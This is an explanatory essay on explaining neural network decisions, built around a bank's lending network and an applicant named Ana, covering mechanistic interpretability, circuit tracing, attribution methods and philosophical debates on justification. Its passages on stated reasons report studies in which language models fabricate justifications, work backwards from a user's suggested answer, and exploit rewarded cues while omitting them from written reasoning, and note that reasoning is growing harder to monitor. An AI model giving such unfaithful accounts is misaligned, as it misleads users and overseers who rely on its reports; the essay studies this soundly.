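A rule can agree with the bank's network on 99% of applicants and still leave out the postcode that decided Ana's case. Researchers who want to know how a network reaches its outputs therefore have to compare more than outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes *behavioural faithfulness*, which means giving the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which also requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's internal activity, layer by layer. For example, an account of the bank's original network is behaviourally faithful to the version with the doubled first unit but gets that unit's activity wrong.

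*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, rather than, say, the procedure that picks a word from the network's output. It must refer to things that exist inside the network. It must trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and it must make predictions that a test could refute. The formula that LIME recovers for Ana, −*i* + 2*m* + *p*, makes good predictions for inputs close to hers, but it is not a mechanistic explanation because no part of it stands for a hidden unit.

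### Testing a mechanism by changing a network's activity

To test a proposed mechanism, researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose an analyst proposes that the third hidden unit in the bank's network is a yes-or-no detector that adds one point for anyone who has a flagged postcode and at least two missed payments. The simplest test is an *ablation*, which switches the unit off. Ana's score then falls from 3 to 2 and the bank approves her, while Ben, who has no missed payments, still scores 0. Both results fit the proposal.

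An *interchange intervention* is a more demanding test. The analyst runs the network on one applicant, records the unit's value, and inserts that value while the network processes someone else. A man who earns 3,000 euros, has missed two payments and lives in a flagged area scores 2 and gets the loan. The analyst then gives his third unit the value it has for a flagged applicant with four missed payments. If the unit were a yes-or-no detector, this would make no difference, because its value would be the same for both people. But the inserted value is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, so the man's score rises to 4 and the bank refuses him. The proposal is wrong because the unit also counts missed payments.

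Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a score in 2022. The score measures how closely the network's outputs after such swaps agree with the outputs the proposed account predicts, and a perfect account scores 1. The analyst could try every swap with three hidden units and a few kinds of applicant, but researchers can only try a sample in a large network.

### One small network worked out almost completely

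The best-known success is an account of how a network does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add this way, then worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, describes the network as a one-layer transformer that adds on a clock with 113 numbers.

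The network turns addition into rotation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the first step as placing each input number at a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 would be a turn of 270 degrees and 5 a turn of 150 degrees. The network then combines the two turns using trigonometric identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*

The total is 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores highest because its angle to the total is zero, and the cosine of zero is 1, the maximum.

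With 113 numbers on the clock, neighbouring answers are only about 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. To separate them, the network uses several speeds of rotation at once. At 40 times the basic speed, for example, neighbouring answers are about 127 degrees apart. Some other wrong answers then land close to the right one, but these are different at each speed, so only the right answer scores high at every speed.

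Nanda and colleagues checked this account by examining the network's weights and activity and by ablating particular frequencies. The account also explained *grokking*, which had been mysterious from outputs alone. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets new ones right. The researchers used their account to measure how much of the rotation algorithm was present at each stage of training. The algorithm had been growing gradually before the sudden improvement, which came as the network removed what it had memorised.

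This meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions about as well as anything does. Even so, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) said a year later that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition was still a challenge, particularly in theory. The task also has an exact mathematical structure that researchers could recognise in the network, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of creditworthiness to look for in a lending model.

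### Circuit tracing: a surrogate with readable parts

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing mechanisms in much larger language models. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. Their attention layers move information between positions in the text, and their MLP layers process the information at each position. Many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so they are hard to label.

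Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLP layers with a new set of units called features. Only a small share of the features are active at any time, and people can often label them, for example as "Texas" or "say a capital". The combination of these features with the original attention layers is called the replacement model. It is a surrogate model, and its training minimises a familiar kind of sum:

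Σ ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*W*‖ · *a*)

The first part measures how far the features' output *ŷ* is from the real output *y* of the MLP layers. The second penalizes active features, where *a* is a feature's activity, ‖*W*‖ is the size of its output weights, and λ and *c* are settings the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off, the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active rather than how strongly. LIME also balances imitation against simplicity, but it imitates only the model's final output, whereas this surrogate has to imitate every MLP layer.

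The imitation is far from complete. For a small 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average and an error of 21.7%. The 18-layer replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so this figure excludes the easiest cases. Matching the next token is also much harder than matching a bank's yes or no, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens.

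To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a *local* version of the replacement model. They copy the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce on that prompt. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers added the missing part themselves. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

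Researchers draw an attribution graph from the local version, showing how strongly each feature and error node affects the others and the output. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so they group similar features by hand to get a diagram a person can follow.

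*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes one such diagram for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The diagram shows one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original Haiku and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used a representation of the state, because the experiment changed the original model and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced "Sacramento".

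Other tests gave weaker results. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first should affect the second according to the graph, then compared this ranking with the effects of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They describe the validation in their case studies as very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes it easier for a proposed mechanism to pass.

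The method sometimes misses what a person would want to know. Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, because this depended on attention patterns that the method takes as given. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal's source.

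Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own rough judgement and does not measure how much of Haiku they understood. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), published that May when the company released tools for applying the method to other models, also describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

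### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

In the previous examples, the difficulty was finding one mechanism that fits, but researchers can also find more than one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai and colleagues, and a later paper by Stander and colleagues proposed different mechanisms for the same model. The two explanations both appeared valid but were inconsistent.

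Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common this is by using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is, and accept either. Both methods always give the same result, but through different intermediate steps. If both inputs are true, for instance, the first check of the first method succeeds, while both checks of the second method fail.

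The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit that adds up the two inputs gives 0, 1 or 2. If we count values above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes whether at least one input is true, but if we count only values above 1.5, it computes whether both are. Each interpretation also has to fit the units that come afterwards, which rules some out, but in this network thousands remained.

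Deleting everything else is a lenient test, because a network with spare capacity may contain many parts that could do the job alone, whether or not the intact network relies on them. Méloux and colleagues therefore also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that carried out their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This result is harder to dismiss, since both algorithms correctly predicted the effects of changing the network's activity. However, Makelov and colleagues have warned that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, and so make the model appear to use a mechanism that it ordinarily does not.

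As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation when the search started from circuits. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four tasks. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest candidate did not narrow the choice to one explanation.

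These are toy networks, and a large language model that has to do thousands of tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that anyone who relies on it has to demonstrate it. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

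Having several explanations is harmless for Ana as long as they all give the postcode the same effect on her score. It is a problem for an engineer who wants to edit the network, because two explanations that pass the same tests may imply conflicting edits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's internal computation is a single target that explanations can match more or less well. Méloux and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, because there can be one fact about how a network works even if current tests do not identify it.

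### Less ambition, and a dispute about neurons

In December 2026 the Anthropic team behind circuit tracing announced a change of priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting problems that do not show in what it writes. A complete account had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate internal activity into text was progressing better. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in its monitoring, though not as its main safeguard.

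Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution it can measure. Two of the leading groups have thus dropped full mechanistic accounts as their immediate goal. They did so partly because safety problems had become more urgent, so their choice does not show that such accounts are impossible.

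Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. He argues that the field misread its early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, each called a pole, and his preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these results in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier estimate of 1.7%, because the two figures measure different things. If Cammarata is right, labelling the parts of a large model will be much easier than most people thought. A mechanistic account would still have to show how the parts work together, and the attribution graphs become hard to follow at that step.

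### Scrambled models and conflicting attributions

Because mechanistic accounts of large models are so patchy, people mostly rely on shorter explanations, which researchers have been testing for longer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. They replaced a model's weights with random numbers and checked whether the explanation changed. If the bank did this to its network and Ana's explanation stayed the same, the explanation could not have depended on what the network had learned.

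Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output. One of the classifiers was Inception v3, a network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. Maps based on plain gradients (how much the output changes with each pixel) and on a method called Grad-CAM changed as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These maps still looked convincing because they picked out the edges of objects, which are in the picture regardless of the model.

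In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that the labels had no real relation to the images. The networks memorised over 95% of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some methods still produced maps that looked much like those for a properly trained network.

Later work questioned the tests themselves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the failures might be due to the images chosen rather than the methods. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a good model and a ruined one may both respond to the same pixels. In 2023 Binder and colleagues showed that a meaningless map can easily pass, since random noise also changes when the model does. They also noted that randomising only the upper layers preserves much of the lower layers' activity, so even a correct map should keep some resemblance to the original. The test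 therefore sets only a minimum requirement, and a method that fails it needs a closer look.

A different approach is to apply several attribution methods to the same decision and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using six methods, among them LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets of tables, text and images. One of their measures is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

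agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

Other measures also compare the order of the features and whether each counts for or against the outcome. The methods often disagreed. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreement in their work. Many practitioners settled it with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

This can happen even when each explanation is correct for its reference applicant, as with Ana's Shapley values. Her missed payments had the largest share against one reference applicant and no share against another, so the agreement between the two explanations is zero with *k* = 1.

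Later in 2022, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the case in question. The methods differ in which altered cases they include in this neighbourhood and how they measure error, and no method can be best for every neighbourhood. Disagreement between two attributions therefore does not show that either is wrong. But it means that a bank can choose among explanations, and an applicant who receives only one cannot know how the others would have differed. Someone who knows how an explanation will be tested can even build one that hides a factor and still scores well.

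### Stated reasons and the cues that changed an answer

Lindsey and colleagues' graph of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 shows two main routes to the answer. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table for single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they lead to the correct answer, 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The graph does not match Haiku's behaviour perfectly, since suppressing the final 9 gave 91 rather than the expected 92.

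When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. This is a good justification because it proves that 95 is right, but as far as the tracing shows, it is false as a causal explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

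A stated reason does more harm when it supports a wrong answer. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku could not compute the cosine, but wrote that it was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. The graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the correct result is 3.

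Other researchers have measured how often a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer, without looking inside the model. They ask a question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the cue makes the model switch to that answer. They can then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they rearranged example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer, which caused the largest fall in accuracy, 36 percentage points for GPT-3.5. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either cue.

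Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or a file that appeared to contain the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the cue out, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

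The researchers also trained models in settings where following an irrelevant cue earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the cue on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

The same design would work for loan decisions. Suppose a language model recommends refusing Ana a loan and cites her income and missed payments, but recommends approval once the bank removes her postcode from the application. The stated reasons may still be good ones, but they leave out a factor that changed the recommendation.

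These experiments measure fidelity, and some also measure coverage, the share of cases or of a model's activity that an explanation accounts for. They do not measure whether the model's answer was right. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model that follows a professor's hint to a wrong answer counts as faithful if it acknowledges using the hint. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is unfaithful even though its sum is correct.

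Some researchers think the cue experiments make written reasoning look less informative than it is, because a model can follow a simple cue without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used more complicated cues and found that models almost always revealed a cue when they had to reason in writing to use it. Written reasoning may therefore be a good guide to decisions that a model could not reach without it.

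That category appears to be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, their written reasoning will account for less of what they do. Testers can still find out whether a cue matters by removing it and asking again, but only if they already suspect that cue.

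## How much causal detail a justification needs

Researchers have come close to complete mechanistic accounts only for very small networks, and shorter explanations can leave out the factor that decided a case. If a bank had to explain its model completely before it could justify refusing an applicant, it could use only very small models. In 2018, a committee of the UK's House of Lords came close to demanding complete explanations. It held that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this requirement delays some uses of neural networks.

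John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan objected, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), that such demands hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Their argument has four steps:

1. To justify an action, one gives reasons at the level of practical reasoning, which is ordinary reasoning about what to do.
2. People meet this standard by citing what they believed and what they wanted to achieve. Nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains.
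3. A tool that supports or replaces a person's decision does the same job, so it should meet the same standard unless there is a relevant difference.
4. Therefore, people can justify a tool's decision without describing the tool's internal workings.

To support the second step, Zerilli and colleagues point out how little anyone knows about human decisions. A judge may state how much weight she gave to each factor in sentencing, but not how her brain arrived at those weights. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects both judges and jurors, even though most try hard to be impartial. Judges also sometimes settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent.

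This evidence shows that institutions accept reasons that are poor causal explanations, but not that they should. If a loan officer refuses Ana because of her accent but cites her missed payments, the officer has broken the standard of justification without anyone noticing, rather than met a modest one. We accept people's stated reasons partly because we assume they are mostly true and partly because we have no good way to check.

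The clerk can often check whether an input affected a network's decision by changing that input and running the network again, but nobody can make a loan officer forget Ana's address and decide again with everything else the same. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines could do much better than people. They didn't think this applied to transparency, because nobody they had read claimed that algorithms could be more transparent than humans. But algorithms can be more transparent about which inputs made a difference, so it seems fair to ask the bank for this test even though a loan officer couldn't provide it.

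### Explaining a network by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli developed the argument in his later paper, accepted in 2020. He claims that an explanation is often good enough for assessing a decision if it is framed in terms of beliefs and goals, or something close to them, and predicts the system's outputs for new inputs much better than chance.

The framing comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. One can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or by treating it as a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win. Dennett calls the last of these the *intentional stance*. It is by far the easiest, and it usually narrows the next move down to a few good ones. It also helps people assess a move afterwards. If a competent player learns that the computer moved its knight because that move ranked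 highest, she can judge whether it was a good move.

Zerilli gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. To explain the decision, the council could scan its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote, but it would be much more useful to give the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as protecting the area's recreational facilities. If the council really acted on those considerations, someone who knows them should be able to predict how it would vote on a similar proposal, so prediction can be used to check the explanation. Prediction is not enough, however, since an exact copy of a neural network would predict its every output without helping anyone understand it.

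In a network, the inputs play the role of beliefs about the case, and the generalisations it learned in training play the role of beliefs about the world. Its goal is the task its designers gave it. Zerilli thinks that something in networks plays the same part in prediction as beliefs do in people, though he does not think that networks literally have beliefs. In one of his examples, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The short explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough for anyone to see that the classification was unjustified.

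His other evidence is weaker. Dressel and Farid found in a 2018 study that an offender's age and number of previous convictions predict *reoffending* about as accurately as a risk assessment tool with 137 variables. He cites the study as showing that those two facts are enough to predict the tool's output. As with the checklist for judges, equal accuracy does not show that the two methods give the same predictions for individuals.

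Zerilli's standard of accuracy is also too low for Ana's purposes. It requires explanations of a network to predict its outputs at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their decisions. The rule that ignores postcodes has a fidelity of 99%, so it would easily pass, and anyone could express it as a belief about who repays loans. An explanation used to justify a decision about one person has to be right about the comparisons that matter to that person, however accurate it is on average.

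Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems give their reasons in good faith, because they are too simple to have motives for deceiving anyone. The bank's network has no such motives, but the bank writes the letter to Ana and may have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. The assumption is also less safe for language models that write out their own reasons, since those reasons often leave out a cue that changed the answer.

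### When Zerilli would ask for more

Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations. One is when the short explanation does not reliably predict the system's behaviour. Engineers also need to know how a system works to repair or improve it. He also suggests that we should expect deeper explanations for simpler systems, because what they do may hardly count as deciding. Ana's bank could easily provide one, since its whole network fits in a small table.

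He also discusses cases in which we know what a system relied on but not how to interpret it. One medical system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Someone who took the correlation at face value might have concluded that patients with asthma needed less care.

Zerilli groups this case with those that need an explanation of the system's design, but a complete listing of the model's parameters would not have helped, because the missing fact was about hospitals. Similarly, if some odd fact, such as the time of day Ana applied, made the bank's network more likely to refuse her, the bank could list every weight and still not know whether that fact was a good reason to refuse her. Justifying a decision can therefore require learning more about the world without learning more about the model.

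### Whether machines are opaque in the same way as people

The argument from human decisions assumes that people and machines do not differ in any relevant way. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenged this assumption in 2022 and argued that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in certain situations. They suspect that whenever a technical detail causes a machine to malfunction, people need an explanation of its design to understand what it did.

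Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control program that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Saying that the program "believed" the plane was about to stall and "wanted" to prevent it predicts the behaviour fairly well, but investigators needed to know about the sensor. Zerilli does make an exception for malfunctions, but he treats repairing them as separate from assessing decisions, and it is hard to keep the two apart. If a software fault doubled the number of missed payments on Ana's record, nobody could justify refusing her by describing what the network "believed" about her.

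Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the idea, that people have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection, while machines do not. This right would explain why we don't demand brain scans from council members even if we could get them, but it gives no reason not to inspect a neural network.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles anything, because he thinks the important question is what the hidden processes might do. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform and predictable. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for very different goals. Hill takes up the fear of writers such as Nick Bostrom that an AI might carry out its instructions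 in a catastrophic way no human would choose, while giving reasons that sound plausible. His more everyday worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

He denies that this is a double standard. If people's minds varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do, he argues, we should not entrust decisions to them either.

The worry about discrimination applies to a lending network, while the fear of catastrophe has little bearing on one that can only approve or refuse. A loan officer prejudiced against a neighbourhood would probably treat everyone from it a little worse, but the network at Ana's bank counts the postcode only against people who have missed at least two payments. An auditor who compared applicants with clean records from different areas would therefore find no difference.

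Zerilli's argument allows for Hill's objection, because he treats equal standards as a starting point that features of particular systems can override. Hill's objection also supports more testing rather than longer explanations. Ana would gain little from a description of every hidden unit, but she has good reason to want someone to look for patterns people would not expect.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* adds that people often regulate their later decisions to fit the reasons they give, whereas explanation systems have no such effect on the models they explain. A loan officer who tells Ana that two missed payments are too many will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with two missed payments, so the officer's statement can become true of later decisions even if it was not quite true of Ana's. But if the bank uses a network and wrongly tells Ana that only her income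 and payments counted, the network will go on using postcodes.

A network with fixed weights is at least consistent, since it always gives the same score for the same inputs. The bank can also regulate itself, which the network can't do. If the bank has told an applicant that it does not use postcodes, it can delete that input and retrain the network. Its statement then works as a commitment, provided that somebody in the bank is responsible for keeping it.

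### Whether these explanations are reasons at all

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explanation methods do not reveal a model's reasons. He considers two kinds of theory about acting for a reason. On the first, a motivating reason is a causal or dispositional state of the agent. But someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On the second, giving someone's reason means showing the decision in a positive light from her point of view. To do this, we must be able to say why she thought it good and assume that she has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.

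He concludes that the output of these methods is better called causal explanations. If users take them for reasons, they may expect too much and rely too heavily on the system. The bank's model added a point because Ana's postcode flag was 1. Telling her that "the model considered your postcode a risk" wrongly suggests that something weighed her postcode and found it relevant.

Zerilli can accept much of this. He says that his talk of beliefs is an analogy, and that a short, accurate explanation without it may work just as well. His claim that people can assess a decision without knowing a model's internals still stands, because it does not depend on whether models have reasons. But if Graff is right, the reasons in a justification have to come from people rather than the model. The bank can learn from the network's score that Ana resembles people who did not repay, but only people at the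 bank can treat that as a reason to refuse her and defend the refusal.

Schmidt, Baum and two colleagues argue that a person who decides on a system's recommendation is responsible for her decision only if she has an explanation of the recommendation available. They focus on cases in which the person and the system disagree. Suppose a loan officer would approve Ana but the network recommends refusal. If the officer has only the network's score of 3, she can only follow the recommendation or ignore it. If she knows that the third point came from Ana's postcode, she can decide whether that should change her mind.

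### Relying on a track record

Some philosophers think a system needs no explanation if it has proved reliable enough. Alex London argues this for medicine. As Buijsman quotes him, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being certain how it works. Trust in theories about why a treatment *should* work has sometimes led to disaster. London concludes that we should choose diagnostic systems for their tested accuracy.

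Buijsman replies that aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnosis is a decision. A doctor who can't explain how lithium acts can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because trials showed that it helps patients with these symptoms. This is a good reply, but it partly supports London's view, since the doctor's reason is itself a track record. To justify a decision about one person with a track record, the doctor has to say which symptoms put her patient in the group that the trials studied. The bank would likewise have to say which facts about Ana put her among the borrowers who tend not to repay.

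Durán and Jongsma, whose regress argument came up earlier, defend a more demanding view called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. High accuracy in a test is not enough to show this. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if the system did well in a test, it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Applying this standard therefore requires knowing at least roughly what a system relies on.

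Maya Krishnan argues that each purpose of explanation can be achieved in another way. A system's reliability can justify relying on it. Developers can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups and examining the training data. When a person and a system disagree, it helps to know which indicators each used. If they agree despite using different indicators, they provide independent support for the conclusion.

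Buijsman's main reply is that a record of good results doesn't show that a particular output is justified. Models do worse on unusual cases, and software can flag a case as unusual but can't determine whether the model handled it sensibly. Knowing which indicators were used doesn't settle disagreements either. The loan officer and the network may both have used Ana's income, payments and postcode and reached opposite conclusions. Somebody then has to examine how each of them used those facts. Even if they agree, their agreement may be weak evidence for the decision, since they could share a bias.

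In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. The link to diet makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%.

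A network that is accurate overall may be much less accurate for people like Ana. Suppose the bank lends to 10,000 applicants as an experiment, whatever their scores, and the network's predictions are right for 9,500 of them, or 95%. If 100 of the applicants have Ana's income, payments and postcode, the network could be wrong about 40 of them, and so only 60% accurate for that group, and still be 95% accurate overall.

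Banks do not usually lend to people they expect to default. The network refuses everyone with Ana's three facts, so the bank never finds out how many of them would have repaid. It has to rely on older loans or on somewhat similar borrowers, and someone has to defend that comparison. The reliability argument is therefore weakest for refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for a justification.

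### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman's 2026 paper also argues against the defenders of reliability on their own terms. People usually use a system's output to make the final decision, and he cites experiments in which an accurate system did not lead to accurate decisions. Institutions also improve by correcting mistakes, and people who object to a decision may accept all the facts but dispute the reasoning, which they cannot do if nobody can tell them what it was.

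He thinks that institutions must be able to explain the *decision*, and that they can often do this without giving up opaque models, by changing the model's role. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests a doctor should run next. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis using only the test results. At one health insurer, a model automatically pays claims with a high enough score, and an employee decides all the others without AI. The employee who rejects a claim can then explain the reasons to the person who made it.

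Ana's bank could copy the insurer. The network would approve everyone who scores below 3, and a loan officer would examine the rest without seeing their scores. If the officer refused Ana because of her income and missed payments, he could explain his decision fully without mentioning the network.

Yet the network would have automatically approved Ana's cousin with the same income and the same missed payments. A person would have examined Ana's application only because of her postcode. The officer's reasons may be good, but the bank did not apply them to her cousin, so they do not explain why it treated the two differently. Buijsman's arrangement works best when the cases that a model approves automatically would also have passed a careful human check. The bank can test this by having its loan officers review a random sample of automatic approvals.

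### What a justification of Ana's refusal has to contain

The debate suggests that a justification of a single decision must state four things. Someone must also check each one, which may take much more work than writing it.

| Part | What the bank states | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Ana's income, her two missed payments and her flagged postcode led to the refusal | Whether the network relied on these facts and on nothing else that matters |
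| Rule and its ground | The bank refuses scores of 3 or more because too many such borrowers fail to repay | The repayment records behind the threshold |
| Data | The income, payments and postcode in Ana's file | Her payslips, payment history and address |
| Reliability | The score predicts repayment well for applicants like Ana | The error rate in a suitable group |

A justification needs all of these. Without the factors, Ana can't tell whether the bank judged her on something irrelevant. Without the rule, she knows that two missed payments counted against her but not why two were too many. If the data are wrong, the rest of the justification doesn't apply to her. And if the score doesn't predict default for people like her, the bank has no good reason to expect her to default, even though it applied its rule correctly.

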